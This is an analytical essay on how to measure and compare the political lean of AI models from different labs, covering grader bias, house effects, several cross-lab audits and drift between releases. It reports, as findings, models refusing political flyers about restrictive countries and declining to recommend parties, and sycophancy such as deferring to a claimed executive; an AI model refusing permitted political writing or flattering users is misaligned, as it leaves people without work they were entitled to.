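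One stated limitation of the analysis is that it leaves out the interaction between the grader and the model under test. For comparing labs, this interaction is the most important part, because a grader may rate its own lab's models more favourably. Suppose lab A's models truly score −10 and lab B's −4, where negative numbers mean left. Lab A's grader rates all models 3 points too far right, and lab B's grader has no general slant. Each grader also moves its own lab's answers 4 points towards the centre.

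| Grader | Score for lab A | Score for lab B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From lab A | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| From lab B | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Average of the two | −6.5 | −0.5 | −6 |
| Each lab grades itself | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The true gap is −6. When lab A's grader scores both labs' models, its 3-point slant doesn't affect the gap because it shifts both scores equally. But its favouritism towards lab A shrinks the measured gap to a third of its true size. Averaging the two graders' results recovers the true gap here because each grader favours its own lab by the same amount. If one favoured its own lab more, half the difference in favouritism would remain as error in the average. When each lab grades only its own models, the equal favouritism cancels, but the 3-point slant of lab A's grader affects only lab A's score and halves the measured gap.

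The replication of the Post's test used two graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, from the same two labs as the models it compared. Sol matched the Post's own labels on 178 of 180 answers. It agreed with 94 per cent of Fable's judgements, while Fable agreed with 85 per cent of Sol's. Most of the disagreements concerned answers written without the word limit, where Fable counted an answer as covering both sides if it mentioned right-leaning ideas, even if the answer gave them little credence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with Sol in nine out of ten of these cases.

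So in the replication, the grading is most open to dispute for the 45-point gap without a word limit. It is least open to dispute for the 16-point gap at the end, because Sol agreed with all 95 judgements it checked there. But agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are fair, for the same reason that agreement between labs is.

### Which test effects cancel

When two labs' models take the same test, the difference between their scores is

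measured gap = (δ_A − δ_B) + (η_A − η_B)

where δ is a lab's effect, as before, and η_A and η_B are the effects of the test on each lab's models. If the test moves both labs' models by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the comparison is sound, however slanted the test may be. If the test moves one lab's models further than the other's, the excess goes straight into the gap, where it looks exactly like a house effect.

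Separating the two brackets requires giving the same releases a second version of the test. Removing the Post's system prompt lowered GPT-5.5's share of one-sided answers by 46 points and Claude's by 34, so 12 points of the published gap depended on that prompt.

Whether the system prompt affected both models equally also depends on the scale. Percentages cannot fall below zero, and Claude started much closer to zero. In odds, the number of one-sided answers for each answer that was not one-sided, GPT-5.5 went from 4 to 0.52 and Claude from 0.76 to 0.10. Both fell by a factor of between seven and eight, so GPT-5.5's odds were about five times Claude's with or without the prompt. The match is partly luck, since Claude's odds fell only sixfold from the 38 per cent that the replication itself measured under the Post's prompt. The near match is still a good reason to fit the lab equation to yes-or-no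 outcomes on the logit scale, where equal proportional changes in odds cancel, rather than to raw percentages.

When a test shifts two models' measured leans by different amounts, their order changes only if the difference between the shifts is larger than the true gap between the models and runs in the opposite direction. No version of the Post's test reversed the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but a single sentence about the asker reversed the order of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, two models from the same lab.

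## Audits that compare models from several labs

Since the spring of 2025, several research teams have each given models from different labs the same test under the same conditions. Their results differ on which labs' models lean furthest left, and some of their rankings of the labs are nearly opposite.

### Ten thousand American raters

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected the most human judgments. Harrison (2025) reports that they put 30 questions, on subjects such as transgender rights and school vouchers, to 24 models from eight companies, then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers without naming the models (*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Grimmer told Fox Business that raters said whether one answer was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias (*AI bias leans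 left in most instances, study finds*). The 180,126 judgments work out to about 500 for each model on each topic.

Negative scores mean that the raters saw a slant towards the Democrats, and zero means that they saw no slant on balance. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, with a left slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. An experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, with a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and no slant on the other 21.

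When the researchers averaged each company's models, OpenAI had the strongest left slant, four times that of Google, which had the weakest. xAI had the second strongest. Republicans saw a left slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats in seven. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but this does not show that DeepSeek has no slant. Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* places DeepSeek's models in the middle of the ranking with those of Anthropic, Meta and xAI, all left-leaning to different degrees.

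The comparison between companies rests on 30 topics and an average of three models per company, regardless of the number of judgments. Results on single topics can also differ from the overall pattern. For example, *AI's Political Architecture* reports that raters saw a right slant in the answer from Amazon's Nova on the death penalty.

The researchers also tested an instruction to be neutral. It made the models use more words such as "complex" and "balance", and raters saw less slant and trusted the answers more. Part of a company's measured lean therefore depends on its instructions to the model. Grimmer added that the models could not judge slant as the human raters did, which is a reason for caution about the audits below that use models as graders.

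In a rerun in late summer 2025, Grok overtook OpenAI's models as the most left-slanted, and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left. Hall, who wrote the essay, discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters. The raters' data are public, so others can check whether the analysis treated Meta's models fairly.

### Three questionnaires and 26 models

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models from 14 labs the Political Compass Test and two similar online quizzes, SapplyValues and 8 Values. Each model took each quiz ten times. The quizzes' websites calculated the scores, so the quiz makers determined where zero falls on each scale. On the Political Compass, all 26 models were left of centre on economics, and all but one were also on the libertarian side of the social axis.

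The table averages the published scores for six labs. Negative economic scores are left-wing, and higher cultural scores are more progressive.

| Lab | Models | Political Compass, economic | SapplyValues, economic | SapplyValues, cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3 | −5.2 | −3.0 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic | 1 | −4.6 | −1.7 | 3.8 |
| OpenAI | 8 | −4.4 | −3.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | −4.1 | −2.3 | 3.4 |
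| Meta | 4 | −3.7 | −1.8 | 2.8 |
| xAI | 1 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 5.9 |

Grok 4 was the only one of the 26 models to score right of centre on economics in SapplyValues, but it was also the second most culturally progressive, after Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single left–right score would hide both facts. Anthropic ranks second from the left on one of the two economic scales and fifth on the other. Across all the models, scores on the two scales correlated at only 0.55, although they are supposed to measure the same thing.

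Sakhawat and colleagues stress that differences between models account for about 90 per cent or more of the variance on most scales. The rest of the variance comes only from repeating identical prompts, so the finding shows that a model gives much the same answers each time it is given the same prompt. It does not show that the model's score would stay about the same if the prompts were reworded, or that models from one lab resemble each other.

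The audit also reports that closed models are more culturally progressive than open ones, with a p-value below 10⁻²⁴. That calculation treats the 110 runs in each group as independent. If the runs in each group came from 11 models taking the quiz ten times each, the p-value is closer to 0.001. The difference is still convincing, but it may partly be a difference between OpenAI and other labs, because OpenAI made seven of the 13 closed models in the audit.

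Sakhawat and colleagues then had the models place about 1,000 news articles on a scale from far left to far right. Of the 26 models, 24 placed the articles further left on average than the news site Ground News did. The quiz results alone do not explain this, because a left-wing reader would be more likely to see a neutral article as right-wing, and a model's economic score did not predict its error. In audits that use models as graders, this tendency could make every lab's answers look further left than people would judge them to be.

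### Writing tasks before a Swedish election

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and letters. They wrote each request in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, for a total of 148,302 requests in Swedish across the six models. Almost all the models followed the positive and negative instructions most of the time, so the neutral requests gave more informative results.

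Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each text from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it), with 0 for a balanced text. The researchers set aside 540 texts for people to grade as a check, but had not finished the check when they published. The check is important because Google made both the grader and one of the models under test.

Zero here means neutral on the proposal as written, which may be left-wing or right-wing. At least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with only nine for Grok. On 50 proposals, at least half of Grok's texts gave only the case in favour. No model mainly opposed any proposal. The wording of the requests probably contributed to this, since the example of a neutral request asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

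One proposal would introduce a third legal gender, and another would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. Comparing a model's answers to the two can separate its lean from its tendency to support whatever it is asked about.

| | Third legal gender | Repeal of the Act | Average support | Conservative lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | +1.92 | +0.73 | +1.19 |
| Average of the other five | +0.83 | +0.79 | +0.81 | −0.02 |

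The last column is the score on repeal minus the score on a third gender, divided by two. A general tendency to support proposals raises both scores equally and so cancels out. Grok and the other models supported the two proposals to a similar extent on average, but only Grok took a consistent side. The proposals are not exact opposites, so the numbers are rough. Grok was also more favourable than the others to deporting dual citizens and to life sentences for teenagers, but its greater readiness to write one-sided texts could explain some of that difference.

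Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's average distance from each party across the 97 proposals for which they had party positions. The Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, were closest to all six models. But after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was statistically significantly closer to one party than to another.

The measure also favours parties with mild positions. A party's position is coded as 1 or 2 for support and −1 or −2 for opposition, never as 0. A model that scored 0 on every proposal would therefore be 1 away from a party whose positions were all mild and 2 away from one whose positions were all strong. It would seem closest to the mildest party, even if that party always took the left's side or always took the right's.

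This problem largely disappears when models are compared on the difference between two distances, the distance to the Social Democrats minus the distance to the Moderates, who lead the right bloc. The parties' mildness then shifts every model's result by nearly the same amount.

| Model | Distance to Social Democrats | Distance to Moderates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.45 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
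| Mistral Large | 1.45 | 1.59 | −0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.60 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.58 | −0.09 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.52 | 1.56 | −0.04 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.00 |

A more negative difference means a position further left. The first four models are too close together for their order to mean much. Grok's place at the other end is better supported because it also moves furthest from the Left Party and closest to the Sweden Democrats, the leftmost and rightmost parties.

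In the university's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, links Grok's texts to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The link is plausible, but the study measured only texts, so it cannot show what caused the difference.

### Voting advice in Japan

Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked OpenAI, Google and xAI models which party to support in Japan's 2026 lower-house election. They used 36,300 invented voter profiles and let the models search the web. Profiles that gave only details such as gender and region served as the baseline for each model.

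With those profiles, GPT-4o Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the ruling conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) 41 to 50 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so less than 5 per cent of the time, but they refused to name a party in 55 and 66 per cent of cases. Miyazaki and Hall attribute the low LDP figures to those refusals and conclude that the models have no uniform left-wing bias.

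The refusals explain only part of the difference. Excluding refusals, the LDP's share was still only about 10 per cent for GPT-5 Mini and 14 per cent for Gemini. Counting every refusal as a recommendation for the LDP would raise the shares to 60 and 71 per cent. The baseline therefore does not support a ranking of the three labs, but it shows that two OpenAI models can behave very differently.

Models from different labs agreed much more when a profile included a left-wing position. When a profile opposed a change to the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Japanese Communist Party rose by between 37 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two smaller parties hold similar positions on that issue, but the models did not favour them in the same way. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the Communist Party keeping its website and newspaper open to AI systems, while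 major news organisations block them. Models also often misidentified the party's newspaper as independent journalism.

Several labs' products share this lean, so a comparison of labs would miss it, and none of the labs need have put it there.

### Refusing to criticise governments

Lean can also be measured on scales other than left to right. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments around the world. It classified the countries using ratings from the campaign group Freedom House. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (Oversight Board, 2026) reports that the models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive ones. The measure here is the difference between the two refusal rates, which would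 be zero if the models refused both groups of requests equally often.

The Oversight Board study covered models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles but declined to write them against the leaders of Thailand, Saudi Arabia and China, PBS News reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

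The Board says it draws no conclusions about particular models, because its test used few prompts and models change often. It also cannot tell whether the pattern comes from training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. It found that models were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because protesters could be in danger. A grader who scored that advice as support for the government would misread it. Meta funds the Board, so any comparison between Meta and its rivals needs an independent check before readers rely on it.

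### The labs' own tests

OpenAI's own test, published in October 2025 as *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025), uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic that range in tone from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scores the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

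The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. Like Santurkar and colleagues' distances from the public, these scores do not show which political side a model favours. Zero is not a practical target, since even the answers OpenAI wrote as a standard scored above it. OpenAI also found that strongly worded liberal prompts made answers less objective than strongly worded conservative prompts did.

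OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of the political responses could show bias under the same estimate.

The test includes no competitors' models, so it does not measure OpenAI's house effect relative to other labs. GPT-5 thinking also graded the models, including itself.

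Anthropic followed in November 2025 with a test of even-handedness that uses mirrored prompts and includes rivals' models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 regraded the answers to a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

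Passing such a pair is questionable, so Claude may well have been the better grader there. But the largest disagreement was over a competitor's score, where a lab's interests are most obviously at stake. Anthropic has continued to report on even-handedness, and the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 also covers refusals and how well the model presents opposing views.

Both companies have an interest in the results, and they choose the prompts, the definition of bias, the grader and when to publish. Anthropic reduces the problem by publishing its test, so anyone can rerun it with a different grader or add a model that Anthropic left out. Publishing the models' answers as well lets others regrade the same text, which separates disagreements about grading from changes in the models. Open data cannot make the choice of topics neutral, though, and a lab can train its next model on public prompts.

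### Where each lab ranks

The table ranks six labs from furthest left (1) to furthest right in five comparisons. The questionnaire columns use the averages given above for the Political Compass economic scale and the SapplyValues cultural scale, and the Swedish column uses the difference in distance to the two leading parties. The Washington Post column uses the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments, taken from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The shares were 80 per cent for OpenAI, 70 for DeepSeek, 43 for Anthropic, 40 for xAI and 7 for Google.

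| Lab | American raters, spring 2025 | Quiz, economics | Quiz, culture | Washington Post, June 2026 | Sweden, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Middle | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Near neutral | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | Middle | 5 | 6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Google | Least slanted | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The Japanese audit, the Oversight Board's study and OpenAI's own test do not give a left–right order of labs, so they have no column.

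The last four columns do not show a consistent order of labs. Among the five labs that appear in all four, no two columns have a rank correlation above 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. The Swedish order is the exact reverse of the cultural quiz's. With only five labs, these correlations are imprecise, and small differences in score can change a lab's rank.

American raters in 2025 and the Post's graders in 2026 both put OpenAI furthest left and Google closest to balance. The two audits used different model releases and graders, but both asked about American politics in English and let the models write their own answers.

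### Why Gemini, GPT and Grok change places

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most neutral answers in the raters' study but the furthest-left economic score on the Political Compass. The difference in format seems a likelier cause than a change in the model. The Political Compass has no neutral option, so a model must agree or disagree, whereas a written answer can present both sides, as Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 93 per cent of its answers to the Post. Google could also have changed the model between the two tests, because the raters saw an experimental version from March 2025 and the quiz was given to a later one.

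GPT's results are harder to explain, because it wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish audit but gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test. In Sweden, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 proposals, compared with 31 proposals for Claude. The Post's 30-word limit does not seem to explain the difference, since the replication in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* found GPT-5.5 more one-sided than Claude with and without the limit. The two audits used different GPT and Claude releases, languages and tasks, any of which could be responsible.

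Grok's measured position depends heavily on the choice of questions. Grok 4 combined centrist economics with progressive cultural views, so a test about transgender rights would place it further left than one about taxes. But Grok 4.3 took the conservative side on gender in Sweden. Because the two audits cover overlapping subjects, this difference more likely reflects a change between releases than the choice of questions, although the language and format also changed. Convovo tested the later Grok 4.7 with another kind of question and found that it mostly recommended Republicans.

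### Combining the audits

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies in one statistical model. For audits, the score of lab j in audit a could be

yₐⱼ = μₐ + sₐ × δⱼ + ωₐⱼ + error

Here μₐ is the audit's zero point, and sₐ converts the common scale into the audit's units. As before, δⱼ is the lab effect, and ωₐⱼ is how much more this audit shifts lab j's results than those of the other labs. The audits correspond to the polling firms in Jackman's model, and each has its own house effect.

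Suppose two audits use the same units and have one lab in common.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit 1 | −10 | −4 | |
| Audit 2 | | −1 | +5 |

Comparing lab A's score in the first audit directly with lab C's in the second gives a gap of 15 points. But lab B, which was in both audits, scored 3 points further right in the second. If its models had not changed, the second audit places models 3 points further right than the first, and the real gap between labs A and C is 12 points. Lab A scored 6 points left of lab B in the first audit, and lab B scored 6 points left of lab C in the second.

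That calculation assumes that the lab-by-audit effect ωₐⱼ is zero, which does not fit the published audits. Where an audit sets its zero point cannot change the order of two labs, yet OpenAI is left of Google in the raters' study and the Post's test but right of it on the Political Compass and, by a small margin, in the Swedish audit. The reversal must come from some combination of lab-by-audit effects, changes between releases and chance. Collecting more answers in each audit would not shrink the lab-by-audit effects.

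Estimating developer house effects requires testing the same releases in several audits, because otherwise a difference between two audits could just as well come from a difference between releases. The Post and Bruinsma and colleagues both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and both found DeepSeek's model further left than Grok. Three of the audits tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, though one used an experimental version. Most other overlaps between the audits involve different releases from the same developer.

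The audits' different units are another obstacle. A rating of −0.17, a Political Compass score of −6.5 and an 80 per cent share of one-sided answers have no common scale. An analyst could divide each audit's scores by their standard deviation across labs, but that deviation depends on which labs the audit included. Adding Grok 4 to a set of otherwise similar models would make the gaps between the others look smaller. OpenAI's scores cannot go into a statistical model that combines the audits, because they have no direction.

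A meta-analysis requires an estimate of each score's uncertainty. Sakhawat and colleagues publish the variation between repeated runs, but this leaves out the variation between questions, which is usually larger. An analyst could estimate that from answer-level data. The Polarization Research Lab offers the raters' data for download in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, but an analyst would need the same from the other audits.

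Rozado could combine four kinds of measurement into one ranking because he applied all of them to the same 20 models. An auditor could do the same with current releases by giving each one the raters' questions, a questionnaire and the Swedish writing tasks. Any differences between the tests' results could then no longer be due to testing different releases.

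## Whether models from one lab lean alike and keep their lean over time

An audit's results apply to a lab as a whole, and to its future models, only if the lab's releases resemble one another more than they resemble other labs' releases, and only if that resemblance lasts. Few audits can test either condition, because most include only one or two releases from each lab. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far, with 18 models from six labs.

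### A consistent order of labs, except on lean

Bosnjakovic's test looks like a reading exercise. Each item is a scenario of two to four sentences with several blanks, and the model picks an option for each. Only one blank counts toward the result, and Bosnjakovic scored its five options from 1 to 5 in advance. The other blanks are decoys that make it harder to detect what the item measures. Language models wrote the items, and other language models screened them.

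The items cover 18 kinds of behaviour. On 14 of the scales, one end is defined as a failure, such as deferring to a user who claims to be a chief executive, or presenting two sides as equal when the evidence strongly favours one. Three other scales measure the direction of a model's views, and neither end counts as correct. In an earlier version of the paper, the directional scales included how far a model treats economic inequality as a moral crisis and how optimistic it is about humanity's future with AI.

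Bosnjakovic ranked five of the labs on each scale by their models' average scores and used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

| | Scales with a defined failure | Directional scales |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scales | 14 | 3 |
| Kendall's W | 0.527 | 0.289 |
| p-value | 0.000006 | 0.48 |
| Average W if the rankings were unrelated | 0.07 | 0.33 |
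| Average correlation between two rankings | 0.49 | −0.07 |

Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest failure score on 13 of the 14 scales, and Meta ranked fifth on ten. Bosnjakovic concludes that labs differ reliably in how well their models avoid failures but not in ideological lean. Three scales are too few to establish the conclusion about lean, which would, if true, be discouraging for anyone hoping to estimate house effects on contested questions.

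### Why the result on lean is weak

The p-values come from a simple formula. With m scales and k labs, the quantity

m × (k − 1) × W

follows roughly a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom if the rankings are unrelated. For the directional scales it is 3 × 4 × 0.289, or about 3.5, which chance would exceed about half the time. But if those three rankings had agreed as well as the failure rankings did, with a W of 0.527, the result would have been 6.3 and the p-value about 0.18. By this formula W would have to reach 0.79 before three rankings of five labs counted as statistically significant. With nine directional scales, even the observed 0.289 would have been enough.

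A directional W also depends on which end of each scale counts as high. Suppose that ranking labs by how much alarm about inequality their models' answers express gives the exact reverse of ranking them by optimism about AI. If the second scale measured pessimism instead, the two rankings would match. The failure scales don't have this problem, because the bad end is fixed. For lean, a researcher would first have to decide which end of each scale is the left, and optimism about AI has no obvious left end.

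Labs could also differ on particular subjects without ranking in the same order across all subjects. The earlier version of the paper compared four labs, which differed most clearly on the inequality scale. Google's models averaged 4.03, towards the "moral crisis" end, and Anthropic's averaged 3.66. In the lab equation, such differences would be lab-by-topic effects, which can be large even when W is near zero.

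### Shuffling models among labs

The result for failures looks much stronger, but its p-value assumes that the 14 scales are independent. The same few models produced all the scores, and several scales measure kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the 14 scales carried only as much information as five independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.03, and with four it would be 0.08.

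Labs can also rank in a consistent order when a lab's models are not alike. Meta's rank depends heavily on one model with 8 billion parameters. If that model is weak at most things, it lowers Meta's average on most scales, and Meta repeatedly ranks last. Sorting the models into five groups by the first letter of their names might also produce a fairly consistent order, because a model that does well on one scale tends to do well on others.

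A better test keeps each model's scores together and randomly assigns the models to groups of the same sizes as the real labs. The analyst calculates W for these groups and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the share of random assignments in which W is at least as high as for the real labs. Related scales stay related in every assignment, and a weak model pulls down whichever group it joins. If W is still unusually high for the real labs, models from the same lab have something in common.

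Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, used a shuffle test to compare three models from Chinese labs with six from labs elsewhere. The test compares the gap between these two groups with the gap for each of the 84 ways to choose three models out of nine. The Chinese labs' models gave no valid answer to 26 per cent of questionnaire items, against 7 per cent for the others, and each of the three had a higher rate than any of the six. No other choice of three models gives as large a gap, so the p-value is 1/84, or 0.012. This is the lowest p-value the test can give when nine models are split into three and six, even though the models were given 14,130 items in total.

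Testing whether models from the same lab lean alike requires many models. Six models, two from each of three labs, can form pairs in only 15 ways, so even a perfect match between pairs and labs gives a p-value of 0.07. Eighteen models can form six groups of three in more than 190 million ways, so a sample the size of Bosnjakovic's is large enough for the test, and an analyst could repeat it without Meta's small model.

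### From a ratio to a variance share

Bosnjakovic also compares the spread between labs' averages with the spread among models within a lab. The ratio ranges from 0.84 to 2.09, depending on the behaviour. A ratio near 1 means that labs matter less than individual releases, because averages of three releases would differ by chance even if labs had no effect. The spread between those averages would be 1/√3, or 0.58, times the spread within labs.

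Removing that part gives the variance share, the fraction of the differences between releases that is due to the lab. If R is the ratio and n the number of releases per lab,

variance share = (R² − 1/n) / (R² − 1/n + 1)

| Ratio of spreads | Variance share | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0 | |
| 0.84 | 0.27 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 2.09 | 0.80 | 0.44 to 0.97 |

This rough calculation assumes that each of the six labs has exactly three models, when three is only the average. The two ratios are also the lowest and highest of a set, so chance probably widened the gap between them, and the true shares are likely to be closer together. A lab's models are also not independent draws if some are versions of the same generation. The intervals in the last column allow only for the small number of labs and models, but they show that the lower ratio is compatible with no lab effect and the upper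 one is not.

The calculation is a standard analysis of variance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) applies it to scores that models from seven providers gave the same texts, and attributes 33.4 per cent of the variance to differences in the providers' overall scoring levels. Its equation has no separate term for individual model releases, so that figure includes both tendencies shared by a provider's models and tendencies specific to one model.

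The earlier version of Bosnjakovic's paper attributed much less of the variance to labs, between 0.5 and 4 per cent. Those are shares of the variation in single answers, most of which comes from differences between items and from noise. Labs could account for 2 per cent of that variation and still account for half of the differences between releases' averages. That version's statistical model also had terms for labs and items but none for releases, so its tiny p-values for differences between labs are too small.

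Labs also differ in how much their own models vary, which a single variance share doesn't show. Anthropic's models stayed within 0.05 to 0.22 points of one another across generations on a five-point scale, while Meta's were much further apart. The lab equation uses the same σ_release for every lab. With enough releases, an analyst could estimate a separate σ_release for each lab, and a new Claude model would then be easier to predict than a new Llama model.

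### Two siblings close together and two far apart

Shao and colleagues' study includes three pairs of models from the same lab. In April 2026, they gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. The questionnaires cover personality, moral values and attitudes to inequality between groups, and yield scores on 20 dimensions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most similar of the 36 pairs of models. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version were also fairly close, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite differed clearly, including on moral disengagement and opposition to equality. Three of the 36 pairs came from the same lab, so one of them would be the closest about one time in twelve even if the lab made no difference.

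Shao and colleagues report that the clusters also "did not reduce to provider origin", meaning whether a lab was based in China, and that some models from different groups were closer to each other than models from the same group.

Models from the same lab also differed in how often they gave a valid answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no valid answer to 17 per cent of items, compared with 2 per cent for Flash-Lite. Each model had up to five attempts at an item, so these were persistent failures to choose an option.

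In the study, a program trained on four runs of the questionnaires could identify which of the nine models had produced a fifth run about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. This shows that each release has a recognisable pattern of answers. To look for a lab's pattern, a researcher could train the program on one model from each lab and see whether it assigned a second model to the right lab.

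There is some evidence that models from the same lab also make similar political judgments. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and one model each from Google and Mistral score 40 actions of recent American presidents from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). The two Claude models' scores were closer to each other than to either competitor's. But four models form six pairs, and only one of those pairs comes from a single lab, so it would be the closest pair one time in six by chance.

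The language of the prompt can widen the differences between one lab's models. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that OpenAI's older models generally leaned left and libertarian in English, but that GPT-3.5 took a more authoritarian, right-wing position in Urdu. It concludes that a model's family does not reliably predict its ideology. A lab effect estimated in English may therefore not hold in other languages.

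### When a pollster changes its method

Pollsters' house effects can change too, and polling models have a simple way to allow for it. In 2017 the New Zealand firm Reid Research began to interview a quarter of its sample online, having previously used only landline telephones. The statistics blog post Free Range Statistics' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) tests whether this altered the firm's house effect. For Reid Research's polls, the second line of Jackman's model becomes

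expected poll result = αₜ + δ + λ × xₜ

with true support αₜ and the usual house effect δ as before. The indicator xₜ is 0 for polls before 2017 and 1 for polls from 2017 on, so λ is the size of the step.

The estimated step was about +1.5 points for the centre-right National Party, with a range from 0 to 3, and about −1 for Labour. Reid Research overstated the Greens by about two points before the change and one afterwards, so the new method seems to have made its Greens figures more accurate. The firm understated New Zealand First by about 1.5 points both before and after the change.

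The model can estimate the step only because it assumes the other firms' house effects stayed constant. It uses their polls to estimate public opinion in 2017 and attributes Reid Research's departure from them to the firm's new method. If every firm had gone online in the same month, the model would have attributed the step to a change in public opinion.

For labs, the obvious place for a step is a new release, and the release effect in the lab equation already provides one. A lab can also change a model's instructions, search tools or filters between releases, and each such change needs its own step. The alternative is to let the lab's lean drift, as true support does in Jackman's model:

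δₜ = δₜ₋₁ + a small random change

Suppose a lab's chatbot scores −6 every week for eight weeks, and then a new release scores −2 for the next eight. A statistical model with a step at the release date would estimate −6 before the release and −2 after it. A drift model that expects changes of half a point a week would spread the jump over several weeks on both sides of the release, so the old version would appear to have started shifting before the lab replaced it. Allowing faster drift would reduce that error, but the estimates would then follow weekly noise.

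### What repeated tests have found

To tell sudden changes in a model's lean from gradual drift, researchers have to ask it the same questions repeatedly and record the answers at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, points out that nobody can recover what a chatbot would have told voters last month.

The largest record of this kind covers the 2024 US presidential election. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November. The study collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The answers showed gradual drift, unexplained day-to-day fluctuation, and sudden changes on September 3, September 24 and October 2.

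The October step appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's switch from the May version of that model to the August version. Nobody has explained the other two. The September 3 step is odd because it appeared in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though not in Google's, and at least two of the Claude models were fixed versions that should not have changed. The researchers also switched to a different version of Perplexity's model on that date. A change in their own querying software may therefore have caused the step, which would make it a result of the testing rather than of anything the labs did.

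These steps are changes in wording, which may have nothing to do with lean. Cen and colleagues turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured its distance from the model's average answer to that question over the whole period. After September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals to predict the vote changed from "It's not possible to accurately predict" to "I apologize, but I cannot predict". *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing ideological bias, argues that a useful audit has to separate such superficial variation from changes in a model's underlying positions.

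Measuring distance from the average can also miss a sudden change in a model's answer. If a model gives one answer for the first half of the study and another for the second half, the average lies midway between them, so the distance is the same before and after the change. In this study, changes in mid-September would have been the hardest to detect.

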